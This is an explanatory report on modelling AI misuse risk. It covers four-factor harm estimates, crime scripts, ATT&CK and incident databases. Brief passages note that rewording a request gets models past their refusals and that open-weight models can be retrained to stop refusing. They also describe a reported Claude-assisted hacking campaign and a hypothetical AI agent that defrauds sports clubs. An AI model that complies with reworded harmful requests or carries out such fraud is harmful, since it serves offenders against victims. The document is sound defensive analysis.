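# Building AI misuse threat models from incident data

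## What a misuse threat model contains and where its evidence comes from

A misuse threat model describes how people could use an AI system to do harm. It covers who those people are, what steps they would take, how often they would try, how often they would succeed and how much damage would follow. The method comes from computer security and national security, where analysts map an attacker's possible routes before an attack takes place. AI companies have adopted it because a general-purpose system that can draft a business letter or repair a program can also draft a fraudulent letter or help write malicious code.

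The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, reports that people already use AI to produce material for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, but that systematic data on how common and how severe these harms are remains limited. For the gravest harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon, there are no recent cases to count. Anyone who builds a threat model therefore has to combine recorded cases with tests and specialists' judgement, and decide how far to rely on the recorded cases.

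### The basic terms

Invoice fraud can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The offender poses as a supplier and persuades a company to pay a false bill.

*Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or commit an offence. Using a chatbot to write a false bill is misuse, whereas a chatbot that tells a patient the wrong dose of a medicine causes an accident. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines for developers, also excludes accidents.

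The *threat actor* is the person or group that carries out or attempts the misuse, such as a gang of four that sends out false bills. Developers often describe the actor vaguely. Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that nobody can properly interpret or compare misuse tests unless the testers first specify the threat actor. Zhang proposes describing the actor by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. Without this description, a finding that a model "helps attackers" could refer to a student or to a state laboratory.

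A *threat model* describes how an actor could cause a harm. A very short one for invoice fraud might be that 260 small gangs use a chatbot to write to firms abroad, each gang tries 100 firms a year, 3% of the firms pay, and each firm that pays loses $12,000. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers prepare a similar account before they train a model, covering the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, how the model's abilities are relevant to each task, and the harm.

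An *AI provider* is a company that runs a model and can see and restrict its use. For example, OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers and can close the account of a user who writes fake invoices with it. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can run without the developer's oversight by downloading its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. OpenAI published one, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, so the same company can be the provider of one model and have no control over how another is used.

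*Safeguards* are the measures by which a provider refuses, detects or stops misuse, such as training a model to decline a request for an invoice in another firm's name. They often fail. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that models will frequently comply with a harmful request once the user rewords it. If the model is open-weight, the user can also retrain it to stop refusing.

The *baseline* is the harm expected if offenders had no AI, such as the invoice fraud that gangs would commit with copied letterheads and text they wrote themselves. *Uplift* is how much AI changes an offender's reach, speed or success from that baseline, as when a gang that could write only in English starts to defraud firms in six languages. The meaning of *marginal risk* is less settled. Bengio and colleagues define it as the risk that releasing a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already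 pose. On that definition, a new model may add almost nothing because an equally able one is already available, even if AI as a whole has added a great deal.

Finally, *exposure* is the amount of use, or the number of people or targets, within which a harm could occur. Ten known frauds committed with a chatbot suggest a much higher rate of misuse if a thousand people use it than if a billion do.

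### The four-factor estimate

A threat model becomes an estimate when its authors put numbers on it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a study from the research organisation SaferAI, use four factors for this:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Risk analysts in other industries commonly use three factors: how often a chain of events begins, how likely it is to run to completion, and how much harm results. Murray and colleagues split the first factor in two for misuse, because AI can increase both the number of people who attempt an offence and how often each of them tries.

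The invented figures below carry the invoice fraud example through the calculation.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs active in the year | 200 | 260 | × 1.3 |
| Attempts per gang | 50 | 100 | × 2 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% | × 1.5 |
| Loss per success | $10,000 | $12,000 | × 1.2 |
| Expected loss per year | $2.0 million | $9.36 million | × 4.68 |

Without AI, the gangs make 10,000 attempts, 200 of which succeed. With AI, they make 26,000 attempts, 780 of which succeed. The uplift is $7.36 million a year. No single factor more than doubles, but the total rises nearly fivefold because the factors multiply.

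The chance of success usually depends on several steps. Suppose that the clerk must believe the bill (40%), a second employee must approve the payment (25%) and the gang must withdraw the money before the bank freezes it (20%). Multiplying these probabilities gives the 2% in the table. If AI makes the bill more convincing and raises only the clerk's step to 60%, the chance of success rises to 3%. Criminologists call this kind of breakdown a crime script, and it lets an analyst see which step AI affects and which steps still depend on the bank.

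Errors in the factors also multiply. If the analyst sets each of the four factors one and a half times too high, the result is about five times too high, an error larger than the entire effect of AI in the example. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts for a range for every factor. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value from each range and multiplies the values. This produces a spread of possible totals.

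Averages also hide correlations between the factors. Suppose half of the 200 gangs are skilled, make 90 attempts a year and succeed 3% of the time, while the other half make 10 attempts and succeed 1% of the time. The averages are still 50 attempts and 2%, which gives 200 successes a year. The true number is 280, because the gangs that make more attempts also have the higher success rate. Modeling each kind of offender separately reduces this error.

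In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) divided cyberattacks by actor, target and method and built separate models for nine scenarios, from amateur phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) to espionage by the most capable states. They based the baseline on historical rates, case studies and expert review. Much of that data predates the wide use of AI by attackers, which makes it suitable for a baseline.

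The team estimated that the AI systems of 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and that no single factor accounted for most of the increase. These results are estimates of uplift, not measurements. Nine human experts judged one scenario, and the team prompted language models to act as experts to produce more estimates. The calculation also assumes that no safeguards limit attackers' use of a system's dangerous abilities. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their stronger argument for publishing the figures is that other specialists can now point to the one they dispute.

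### Can it, how well, and do people?

Analysts need some reason to think a system is useful to an offender before they can fill in the four factors. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides this problem into three stages (plausibility, performance and observed use), each with its own question about a system X and a harmful use Y.

At the plausibility stage, researchers test whether X can do Y even once. The usual method is red-teaming, in which testers act as hostile users. One success shows that X can do Y, but a failure doesn't rule it out, because the testers may not have found the right approach. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They mention a study in which the opening words "Take a deep breath" improved a model's performance, and they ask how testers could ever be sure that no better prompt exists.

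The performance stage concerns how reliably and cheaply X does Y, and how much better it does so than the tools an offender already has. In one experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. Legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often, so a campaign using invented constituents could plausibly work. A study of biological risk shows why the comparison with existing tools matters. Students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and the result attracted policymakers' attention. The study did not examine whether the chatbot outperformed an ordinary search engine, and later work that did measure uplift had less clear results.

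In the last stage, observed use, investigators look for evidence that people actually use X for Y. They record the application, the actor and the frequency, any of which can differ from what analysts expected. Goldstein and Sastry give the example of US government analysts in the 1980s, who feared that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

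A positive finding at one stage does not guarantee one at the next. A chatbot may produce a passable false bill but be no better at it than a template from the internet. Even if it is much better, gangs may ignore it because their present method makes them enough money. The stages can also occur in reverse order, as when investigators find a use that no tester had thought of and testers then measure it. Plausibility helps analysts decide whether a scenario deserves a model. In terms of the four factors, performance bears mainly on the chance of success and the effort per attempt, while observed use is the most direct evidence of how many actors there are and how often they try.

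### Recorded cases, tests and expert judgement

The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to draw on real data, case studies or expert opinion as evidence for a threat model, and it accepts a mixture of the three.

Recorded cases consist of incidents, meaning events in which the use of an AI system led to harm or an attempt at harm, and crime records from before AI. They document what real offenders chose to do, so analysts don't have to guess. They are good evidence for the baseline where ordinary fraud or ransomware has a long history, but much weaker evidence for uplift at present. Murray and colleagues judged AI incident reports too scarce for robust statistics and added that old incidents may reveal little about new models. Some cases also go unrecorded. Goldstein and Sastry warn that if undetected cases differ systematically from detected ones, collecting more of the detectable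 kind can make the bias worse.

Tests of models include red-teaming, benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a score) and uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI system with people who have only, say, the internet. Their great advantage over incident records is that a developer can run them before release. But the results age quickly. On Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, and Claude 4.5 solved about 60% the following year. The tests also measure only ability, which is just one factor in harm. A Cybench score doesn't indicate how many criminals will use a model or how much they will steal.

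Threat modellers use expert judgement to link test results to harm. Murray and colleagues asked specialists questions roughly like this: if a certain task is the hardest coding task that a model can solve, how likely is a criminal group with that model to develop a certain kind of malware? In more formal versions, such as a Delphi study, the experts make estimates, discuss them and then revise them. Experts can give a judgement on any question, even about events that have never happened, which makes their judgement useful but also easy to trust too much. Goldstein and Sastry cite a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers, most of which had a success rate below half. They also note that some experts badly underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics.

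### Conjecture and forecast

A threat model that relies on judgement is a reasoned forecast, rather than conjecture, if it states its assumptions and could turn out to be wrong. "Criminals could use AI to increase fraud significantly" is conjecture because it specifies no actor, period or amount, so almost any later figure would be compatible with it. In the invoice example, an analyst might predict that yearly losses will rise from $2 million to between $6 million and $13 million, provided that the chatbot stays on public sale and the banks do not change their checks. If losses stay at $2 million while both conditions hold, the forecast was wrong, and the analyst can look for the factor that caused the error. Murray and colleagues argue for numbers over words such as "significantly" for this reason, since reviewers have something to examine if a predicted tenfold rise in damage does not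 appear in the yearly figures.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, compared the thresholds at which its members' cyber rules call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Several of these thresholds rely on vague wording, such as whether a model gives "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift. The Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement about what these words mean, and that this may make it harder to compare companies' safety benchmarks. It recommends that companies write down the skills, tools and resources an attack requires, and revise those assumptions as incident reports and other new information come in.

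Putting a number on the risk of a rare harm does not make the estimate testable. If an AI-assisted catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, ten years will pass without one about 90% of the time. If the true chance is ten times smaller, that will happen about 99% of the time, so analysts could not tell the two estimates apart within any useful period. They can do better by also forecasting the earlier steps, such as how many people will seek help with a pathogen or how many will obtain the materials, since some of these forecasts can be checked much sooner.

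### Release decisions, tests and laws

The quality of a threat model matters because companies and governments act on it. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because of cybersecurity concerns. Zhang reports that, for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the company could not confidently rule out help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes, a finding that is meaningful only because it specifies the actor. Threat models also determine what companies test. The Frontier Model Forum advises its members to identify the steps that hold attackers back and focus their safety work there, so testers who rely on a mistaken account of the offence will focus on the wrong step.

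Threat models get little outside scrutiny. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses companies' published rules, quotes one developer that describes threat modelling as "fundamental to our outcomes-led approach". It gives that developer only 25% for independent validation, because outside experts took part in the developer's exercises but did not review the finished threat models.

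California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they govern and reduce risk, and the European Union's AI Act imposes similar documentation requirements. Legislators who want to go further face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but harm may occur while they wait for conclusive data.

The dilemma is hardest for developers of open-weight models, who must estimate misuse before there is any record of it for that model and cannot recall released copies once cases appear. A provider that hosts its own model can still tighten safeguards or withdraw the model if cases show that it underestimated misuse.

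## Crime scripts: describing an offence step by step

The invoice fraud estimate multiplied the chances of three steps. If the analyst had missed a step, or included one that offenders skip, the result would have been wrong. Criminologists use crime scripts to identify the steps in an offence. A script describes the steps in order, from preparation to aftermath, and lists the people, equipment and places that each one requires.

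### What Cornish borrowed from cognitive science

Derek Cornish, a criminologist at the London School of Economics, set out the method in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994). He was interested in situational crime prevention, which tries to stop offences by changing the situations that give people the opportunity to commit them. This requires detailed knowledge of how people commit a particular offence. Researchers knew a good deal about some moments, such as how a burglar chooses a house, but much less about what came before and after.

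Cornish had run into the problem while advising on a London police officer's study of "ringing", in which thieves disguise stolen cars and resell them. He describes the episode in a chapter of the *Proceedings of the International Seminar on Environmental Criminology and Crime Analysis*, edited by Zahm and Cromwell (1994). The researchers surveyed stolen-car squads around the country and expected to hear about many different methods, but the squads gave fairly similar answers. Cornish suspected that they had described a typical ringing offence instead of the cases they handled. The questionnaire interested him more than the answers, because to write it, the officer had to set out the steps of the offence in order: theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal.

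Cognitive scientists already had a format for such sequences. In the 1970s, Roger Schank and Robert Abelson were trying to program computers to understand stories. A reader who learns that a man ordered soup and later paid for it assumes he ate it, because the reader knows how restaurants work. Schank and Abelson called this stored knowledge of a routine a script. In their restaurant script, a customer enters, waits for a seat, gets the menu, orders, eats, gets the bill, pays and leaves.

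Cornish adopted the idea because offenders have routines too. In a car theft, each step makes the next one possible, so the thief has to get into the car before starting the engine. The theft also has a cast, props and locations. After enough practice, the offender goes through the steps with little thought, which helps explain why many crimes look simpler and more impulsive than they are.

### The nine scenes

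Cornish's template for any offence has nine scenes. He adapted it from work by Leddo and Abelson, who had looked for scenes that very different scripts share. The table applies the template to Cornish's example of joyriders who steal a fast car to show off their driving. The last column lists what he suggested could go wrong.

| Scene | What the offender does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Gathers tools | He forgets the metal tube for breaking the ignition lock |
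| Entry | Enters a car park | The car park is closed |
| Pre-condition | Loiters without attracting attention | Security staff notice him |
| Instrumental pre-condition | Selects a car | There are no Ford Cosworths |
| Instrumental initiation | Approaches the car | The driver returns |
| Instrumental actualisation | Breaks in | The car is too secure |
| Doing | Takes the car | An immobiliser stops the engine |
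| Post-condition | Reverses out of the bay | He crashes into a wall |
| Exit | Leaves the car park | The gates are shut for the night |

In the pre-condition scene, the offender waits for the right circumstances or creates them. In the instrumental scenes, which serve the main action, he picks the target, approaches it and gets past its defences. Cornish admits that the boundaries can blur, and that analysts may disagree about when "doing" ends, for example whether it ends when a burglar picks up the television or when he leaves with it.

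The template is useful partly because it shows where information is missing. When Cornish fitted an existing study of car thieves to a sequence of scenes, he found very little about preparation, the search for a car, setbacks or what happened to the car afterwards. He might not have noticed these gaps if he had only summarised the thieves' accounts.

### Tracks and levels of detail

People can commit the same legal offence in several distinct ways, and Cornish calls each one a track. Some joyriders only want transport. They reject cars with alarms, choose an older Ford Cortina, force the lock with a screwdriver and abandon the car the next day. The joyriders in the table want a high-performance car to show off in. Better locks on expensive cars would obstruct them but make no difference to those who only want transport.

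Tracks are the most specific level in a hierarchy of crime descriptions. Mugging on an underground train is a track of robbery from the person, which is a kind of robbery, which is a kind of theft. Cornish advises analysts to begin with one specific instance and generalise only as they collect similar ones. He particularly warns against using legal categories, because lawyers drew them up for other purposes.

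"AI-enabled fraud" is too general a description to break into steps. A fake bill from a supplier, a fake order from a boss and a romance scam need separate tracks, because AI may help with a different step in each, and different people are in a position to notice.

### How analysts build a script

In *Toward a More Structured Crime Modelling Method*, Dehghanniri and Borrion reconstruct the usual procedure for writing a crime script from 83 studies that gave some detail about it. They divide the procedure into eight stages. The analyst states the script's purpose, decides what information it needs, chooses sources, checks and supplements them, extracts the relevant actions, chooses a format such as a table or flowchart, puts the actions in order and evaluates the result.

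Each kind of source has gaps. Court and police files describe real cases in detail, but only cases that reached the authorities. Interviews can also cover motives and abandoned attempts. Cornish recommends asking offenders about specific occasions, including failures, because general questions tend to get general answers. Computer logs record the time and order of events but omit whatever happened offline. Analysts therefore often combine sources. One study of online piracy, for example, checked court records against other documents.

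Hutchings and Pastrana (2019), in *Understanding eWhoring*, describe most of these stages of a fraud in which the offender poses as the person in stolen sexual images and charges victims for pictures or chat. They searched Hackforums, a website where offenders teach one another, for thread headings with words such as "guide", and used a classifier to remove threads that asked for help instead of offering it. This left 297 threads containing 6,519 posts by 2,401 members.

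One researcher then coded the posts, labelling each passage by the action it describes and using a written codebook to keep the labels consistent. The researcher sorted the actions into Cornish's nine scenes and revised the arrangement as new information turned up. Offenders learn the method in the preparation scene, obtain images in the entry scene, and invent a name and backstory in the pre-condition scene. For each scene, the team also noted what offenders found difficult. For example, overused images are a problem because a suspicious customer can search for them online.

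Hutchings and Pastrana used a single coder, so they could not measure disagreement between coders. They write that this removed any concern about agreement, but a second person might have labelled the same posts differently. The forum posts are also a biased source. Members earn reputation points for tutorials, some copy other people's, and there are signs that they keep the most profitable methods to themselves. The resulting script describes what offenders teach, which may differ from what the most successful ones do.

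A finished script can also be tested on cases that weren't used to build it. Cornish notes that marketing researchers collect individual scripts from salespeople, combine them into a typical one and then validate it on a new sample of salespeople. Crime analysts could do the same by holding back some of their cases. Dehghanniri and Borrion found that none of the studies they reviewed explicitly addressed how to evaluate a finished script.

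### What reviews found wrong with published scripts

Dehghanniri's doctoral thesis, *Goal-driven Elaboration of Crime Scripts*, reviewed publications from 1994 to 2016 and found 100 original scripts in 61 of them. Eleven of the 61 gave no information about their data, and 22 relied entirely on material that other people had collected. Most analysts had worked by intuition, without a recognised procedure, and had published too little about their method for anyone to repeat it. Dehghanniri also found no empirical test of what scripting contributes. *Crime scripting* (Dehghanniri and Borrion, 2021) extended the review to 2018. *Introducing object-oriented modelling to cybercrime scripting* (2024) still calls the method underdeveloped and argues that the great variety of approaches casts doubt on the reliability and validity of the results.

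Dehghanniri and his colleagues tested how much a script depends on its author. They gave 21 Dutch students a 25-minute lesson in scripting and then showed them a silent 33-second recording of an armed robbery in a shop, on a loop for 15 minutes. The students listed 40 different steps in total. Only five appeared in more than half of the scripts: the robber enters, threatens the staff with a gun, tells them to fill a bag, takes the bag and leaves. Nineteen steps appeared in one script each.

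The steps that most students left out could matter for prevention. A customer leaves just before the robber walks in, which may have influenced the robber's timing, and he threatens the staff again on his way out, probably to stop them from raising the alarm. Some students also added details they could not have observed, such as the robber's need for money and his plans for spending it. One reported what he said, although the recording had no sound. Experienced analysts might agree more, since the students were beginners writing in a second language about a single video. But analysts who work from different files have more room to diverge than students who all watched the same recording.

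In another experiment, Dehghanniri asked people to script the theft of a bank card and gave the groups different information about how their scripts would be used. Participants tended to select details they thought relevant to the stated use and ignore others. AI threat models are open to the same bias, because an analyst who sets out to show where AI helps criminals is likely to emphasise AI in the script and neglect other details.

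Ekblom and Gill (2016), in *Rewriting the Script*, argue that the concept Cornish took from Abelson was unclear in important ways and too narrow for the work that criminologists now do with it. In Cornish's own papers, "script" can mean the routine in an offender's head or the fuller account that an analyst assembles from several sources. He recognised the risk of confusion and cautioned that "Crimes are, of course, not scripts". The distinction matters because an analyst's tidy sequence does not prove that any offender planned the crime that way. Ekblom and Gill also observe that even strictly empirical descriptions of behaviour attribute purposes to people. For example, "loiters without attracting attention" includes a guess about what the person intends.

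### The Cyber Kill Chain and ATT&CK

Computer security specialists have their own ways of breaking an attack into steps. Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, found that computer security researchers and environmental criminologists had studied cybercrime largely separately. Their paper lists crime scripting among the techniques that criminologists could contribute.

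The defence company Lockheed Martin developed the Cyber Kill Chain to describe intrusions into computer networks. It has seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing a malicious file), delivery, exploitation of a weakness, installation, command and control of the infected machine, and actions on objectives. The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour. It groups techniques such as phishing under tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims, such as getting into a network. Anthropic, among others, uses ATT&CK to classify misuse. A companion format called Attack Flow lets analysts join the techniques into a diagram with branches and loops.

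A fraudster who sends a fake payment request may need only an email account, so the Kill Chain's weaponisation, exploitation, installation and command and control stages stay empty. Everything that happens to the money falls under "actions on objectives". ATT&CK suits the case better because it has entries for impersonation and financial theft. But a list of techniques would not include that the request sounded wrong to the treasurer, or that somebody had to find a bank account for the proceeds.

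| Format | What an analyst can record | What tends to drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Kill Chain | The order of a network intrusion | Branches, and offences that need no break-in |
| ATT&CK | Precise, comparable techniques | Order, and much of what happens outside computers |
| Attack Flow | Techniques in order, with branches and loops | Readability for people without technical training |
| Crime script | People, money, places and decisions, before and after the offence | The technical detail that a security team needs to block an attack |

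Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, recommends using these formats together. It compares ATT&CK techniques to building blocks, an Attack Flow diagram to an engineer's blueprint, and a crime script to an architect's artistic impression of the finished building. The comparison also suggests a weakness, perhaps unintentionally, because a crime script can be convincing even if the offence it describes would not work.

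### A worked example: the fake request from the boss

In 2026 Talos published a crime script for business email compromise, a fraud in which someone with authority to make payments receives an urgent request that appears to come from a superior. The script was based on an attempt to defraud a small community sports club. The email asked for a modest sum, which made the stated reason plausible, but its tone was slightly off and the treasurer became suspicious. The case was unusual because criminals had generally aimed this fraud at larger businesses. They had to research each target by hand, which was hardly worth the effort for a sports club.

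The general script has seven steps. The table marks the steps Talos expects AI to make cheaper and adds the laundering that follows payment.

| Step | What happens | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The offender does the research, which includes choosing the victim, the person to impersonate and the pretext | Much cheaper, because AI can automate work that used to take a person's time |
| 5 | The offender writes the request | Cheaper, because AI can tailor the text to each organisation |
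| 6 | The offender sends the request | Talos identifies no saving |
| 7 | The victim decides whether to pay | No direct saving, though a better message may persuade more people |
| After payment | The offender launders the money before anyone notices | Talos identifies no saving |

The reason small victims become worth attacking is arithmetical. An offender's expected profit from one attempt is

chance of payment × (sum requested − cost of laundering) − cost of preparation

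In an example with invented figures, 2% of targets pay and laundering costs $500 per successful payment. Preparing one attempt costs $200 in working time by hand, or $2 with AI.

| Target | Expected profit, by hand | Expected profit, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sports club, $1,500 | −$180 | $18 |
| Company, $50,000 | $790 | $988 |

AI raises the profit from the company by about 25% and turns the loss on the club into a small gain. An offender working by hand has to ask for at least $10,500 to break even, but with AI he needs only $600. Far more organisations can afford to lose $600 than $10,500, and one offender can now approach thousands of them.

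The threshold in this example cannot fall much further, because $500 of it is the cost of laundering, which the offender would have to pay even if research were free. Laundering is common in other frauds too. *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet* (Leclerc and Morgenthaler, 2023) reviewed scripts for different kinds of internet fraud and found three shared elements: communicating with the victim, recruiting enablers, and using money mules, people who pass stolen funds through their own accounts. In the Talos script, AI helps with communicating with the victim. If offenders cannot find mules as fast as they can send emails, the supply of mules will limit how far the fraud grows.

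The script also affects the four-factor estimate, which needs separate rows for companies and clubs. AI multiplies the attempts per offender but lowers the average loss per success, because the new victims are smaller. Applying the average loss from the company track to all the new attempts would greatly overstate the damage.

Talos has shown that this shift is plausible but has not measured it. Its account of the sports club does not establish that the sender used AI, and a patient fraudster could have written that email without it. If Talos is right, reports of this fraud should include a growing share of clubs, charities and very small firms, and the typical loss should fall.

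### Offences that branch or improvise

Cornish's crime scripts allow for offenders who change their plans, so the steps need not follow one fixed order. Unlike diners in a restaurant, an offender works among people who do not know their parts or refuse to play them, so experienced offenders learn alternatives for the obstacles they meet most often. A script can include these alternatives as different actions within a scene, as short cuts between scenes or as separate tracks.

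Cornish pictured the five stages of ringing as cubes on an axle, with each face of a cube showing a different way to carry out that stage. With only two methods per stage there are 2⁵ = 32 possible routes, although only a few may work in practice. The picture helps an analyst ask which route offenders would switch to if their present one were blocked. It also shows how quickly a complete script becomes unmanageable.

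New behaviour is harder to capture in a script. Cornish cites a British newspaper report from 1993 about joyriders who used a radio scanner to locate police cars and then rammed them one after another. He thought someone had probably bought the scanner originally to avoid the police during other crimes. Nobody scripting joyriding a year earlier would have had a reason to include that scene. Cornish argues that people have to plan a new crime before it can settle into a script, and that crime controllers should concentrate on behaviour that has become routine. The first few cases of a new form of AI misuse may therefore be a poor guide to the eventual method.

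### Operations that an AI agent largely carries out

Suppose a fraudster tells an AI agent, a system that carries out a chain of actions with software tools, to defraud sports clubs. The agent finds several thousand clubs, writes to each treasurer and answers the replies. The fraudster supplies a bank account and checks the balance.

A script still works for any single victim, because the agent must identify a treasurer before it can write to one. Across the whole operation, the steps no longer follow a single order, because the agent may be researching one club while it replies to another. Cornish's distinction between cast and props is also hard to apply. The agent chooses targets and wording, as an accomplice would, but the person set the goal and is still misusing a tool. The most useful addition to the script is a column that records who or what made each decision.

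The psychological side of the concept applies less well to offenders who use AI agents. Cornish's offenders learn a routine through practice, whereas someone with an agent might commit a fraud without being able to describe its steps, so interviewing them would reveal little. The agent's logs could give a more exact sequence than any interview, but another run might reach the same result through different steps. An analyst would therefore need many logs and would do better to script the purpose of each step than the particular action. Steps the agent could not perform, such as recruiting money mules, would stay in the script as human work.

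### Harms with no single event

The nine scenes lead up to a main action, which Cornish calls "doing". Some harms have no single main action. A group that runs fake accounts for two years to weaken trust in an election commits thousands of small acts, none of which is itself the harm. An analyst can script how the group creates accounts, writes posts and publishes them, but the loss of trust depends on how many people saw the posts and how they interpreted them. The script therefore has to be combined with a separate estimate of the posts' effect.

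In the image fraud that Hutchings and Pastrana studied, the script leads to a payment by a deceived customer, but the people in the stolen images are also victims. Their harm begins when offenders obtain the pictures in the second scene and continues for as long as copies circulate, long after the offenders' part is over. For complicated endings, Cornish suggests dividing the main action into stages or writing a linked script for what follows. Here the analyst would need one script for the fraud and another for the spread of the images, with different victims and measures of damage.

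### When a script is evidence

A script is evidence to the extent that readers can trace its steps to real events. Dehghanniri recommends that analysts mark each step as observed or inferred. The Talos script contains both kinds. The request to the treasurer and the treasurer's suspicion come from an actual case. The automated research in steps 1 to 4 is an informed inference about what AI makes possible, which Talos acknowledges by introducing the script as one that "we can imagine".

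A script is stronger when it draws on several independent cases of the same track, especially if they include failed attempts, because failures show which steps are difficult. It is also stronger when a second analyst reaches a similar sequence from the same material. A script assembled from general knowledge can still suggest what to look for, but it misleads readers who treat its smoothness as a sign of accuracy. The ringing survey might have misled in the same way if Cornish had taken the squads' agreement as proof that all thieves worked the same way.

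A crime script's entries about AI usually have the weakest evidence. Mai (2026) notes in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, a paper on the UK AI Security Institute's fraud tests, that incident reports rarely specify which models offenders used or how existing defences performed. An analyst may therefore know that an offender sent a persuasive message but not whether AI wrote it, or whether the offender could have managed without AI.

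Even a well-sourced script contains little information about frequency. The 297 forum threads are good evidence that offenders teach a particular fraud and of how they teach it, but not of how many readers try it or what share of customers pay. In a four-factor estimate, an analyst can use the script to identify which probabilities to multiply, but not to estimate their values.

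## Incident databases built from published reports

Public collections of AI incidents are the obvious place to look for the numbers that a crime script lacks. Researchers commonly cite the AI Incident Database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries), and the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC). All three depend on material that is already public, mostly news articles.

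These databases differ in what they count as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) noted that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. An analyst who uses a figure from one of the databases therefore needs to know its criteria for including cases.

### How a case becomes an entry

Anyone can submit an event to the AI Incident Database, and its organisers encourage people to do so even if they doubt that the event qualifies. Editors then group the reports about each event under a numbered incident. To start the collection, a research assistant took a list of links that two researchers had assembled, searched Google for related terms and read the promising results on the first three pages. The database therefore describes its contents as "public incidents", not as everything the industry knows about.

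The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The harm is "alleged" because editors record what published sources claim and do not rule on every claim themselves, which is also why many of their headlines include "reportedly" or "purportedly".

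An incident also requires an event. According to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022), two years after the database opened, its editors had a backlog of submissions that described a risk but no event, so they created a separate category for them, "issues". An article warning that chatbots could write false bills would be an issue, and a report that a company had paid such a bill would be an incident. The distinction helps threat modellers separate what AI could do from what people have done with it.

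Entry numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached at least 1,828 by autumn 2026, which roughly indicates its size. Many entries do not involve misuse. In September 2026 the recent entries on its home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, included an accident in which a transcription tool added a false claim of drug use to a patient's medical record. They also included two deliberate cases, one of a man accused of making sexual images of a former neighbour and one of police officers who had used a licence-plate reader to follow their partners.

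Another recent entry concerned a man who stabbed three young boys in Zurich and had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack. The attack happened in October 2024, but the report in the database dates from his trial almost two years later, so anyone who counts cases by year has to decide which date to use.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a more automated process, in which a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor's software identifies the groups that involve AI harm and generates a summary and an explanation of the label it assigned. The OECD still marks the monitor as a beta version. It replaced the detection method in November 2024, so a change in the monitor's counts around that date may be due to the new method.

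The OECD calls an event an incident if the development or use of an AI system caused actual harm, and a hazard if the system could plausibly have caused harm but did not. One OECD entry concerns advice to open accounts at several banks after a cyberattack on a government department, in which the attackers had probably used AI tools. The software labelled the entry a hazard because no bank customer had lost money or access. That label refers only to the banks, so an analyst counting attacks on government departments would have to treat the entry as an actual attack.

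AIAAIC relies on people to review its cases. It defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. This definition fits a theft better than a slow campaign to weaken trust in an election, which may never involve a sudden event.

Two of the collections include the same case, which shows the effect of these rules. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. The OECD's software-written headline, *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), presents this as fact. The human editors of the AI Incident Database wrote that the group "reportedly" did so, and filed ZDNET's *AI doesn't just assist cyberattacks anymore* (2025) and 33 other reports under the same entry. One of the reports the database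 lists is about growing doubts over Anthropic's account.

### What one entry stands for

Each collection counts that campaign once, although it had about 30 targets. Other entries range from a single victim to a year of activity. One in the AI Incident Database covers a Hong Kong bank manager whom thieves reportedly deceived with a cloned voice in a $35 million fraud. Another covers a platform that several scam networks reportedly used, with $75 million in proceeds. A third covers a year of Microsoft's work against fraud, in which the company reportedly stopped $4 billion in attempts and blocked 1.6 million automated sign-ups an hour.

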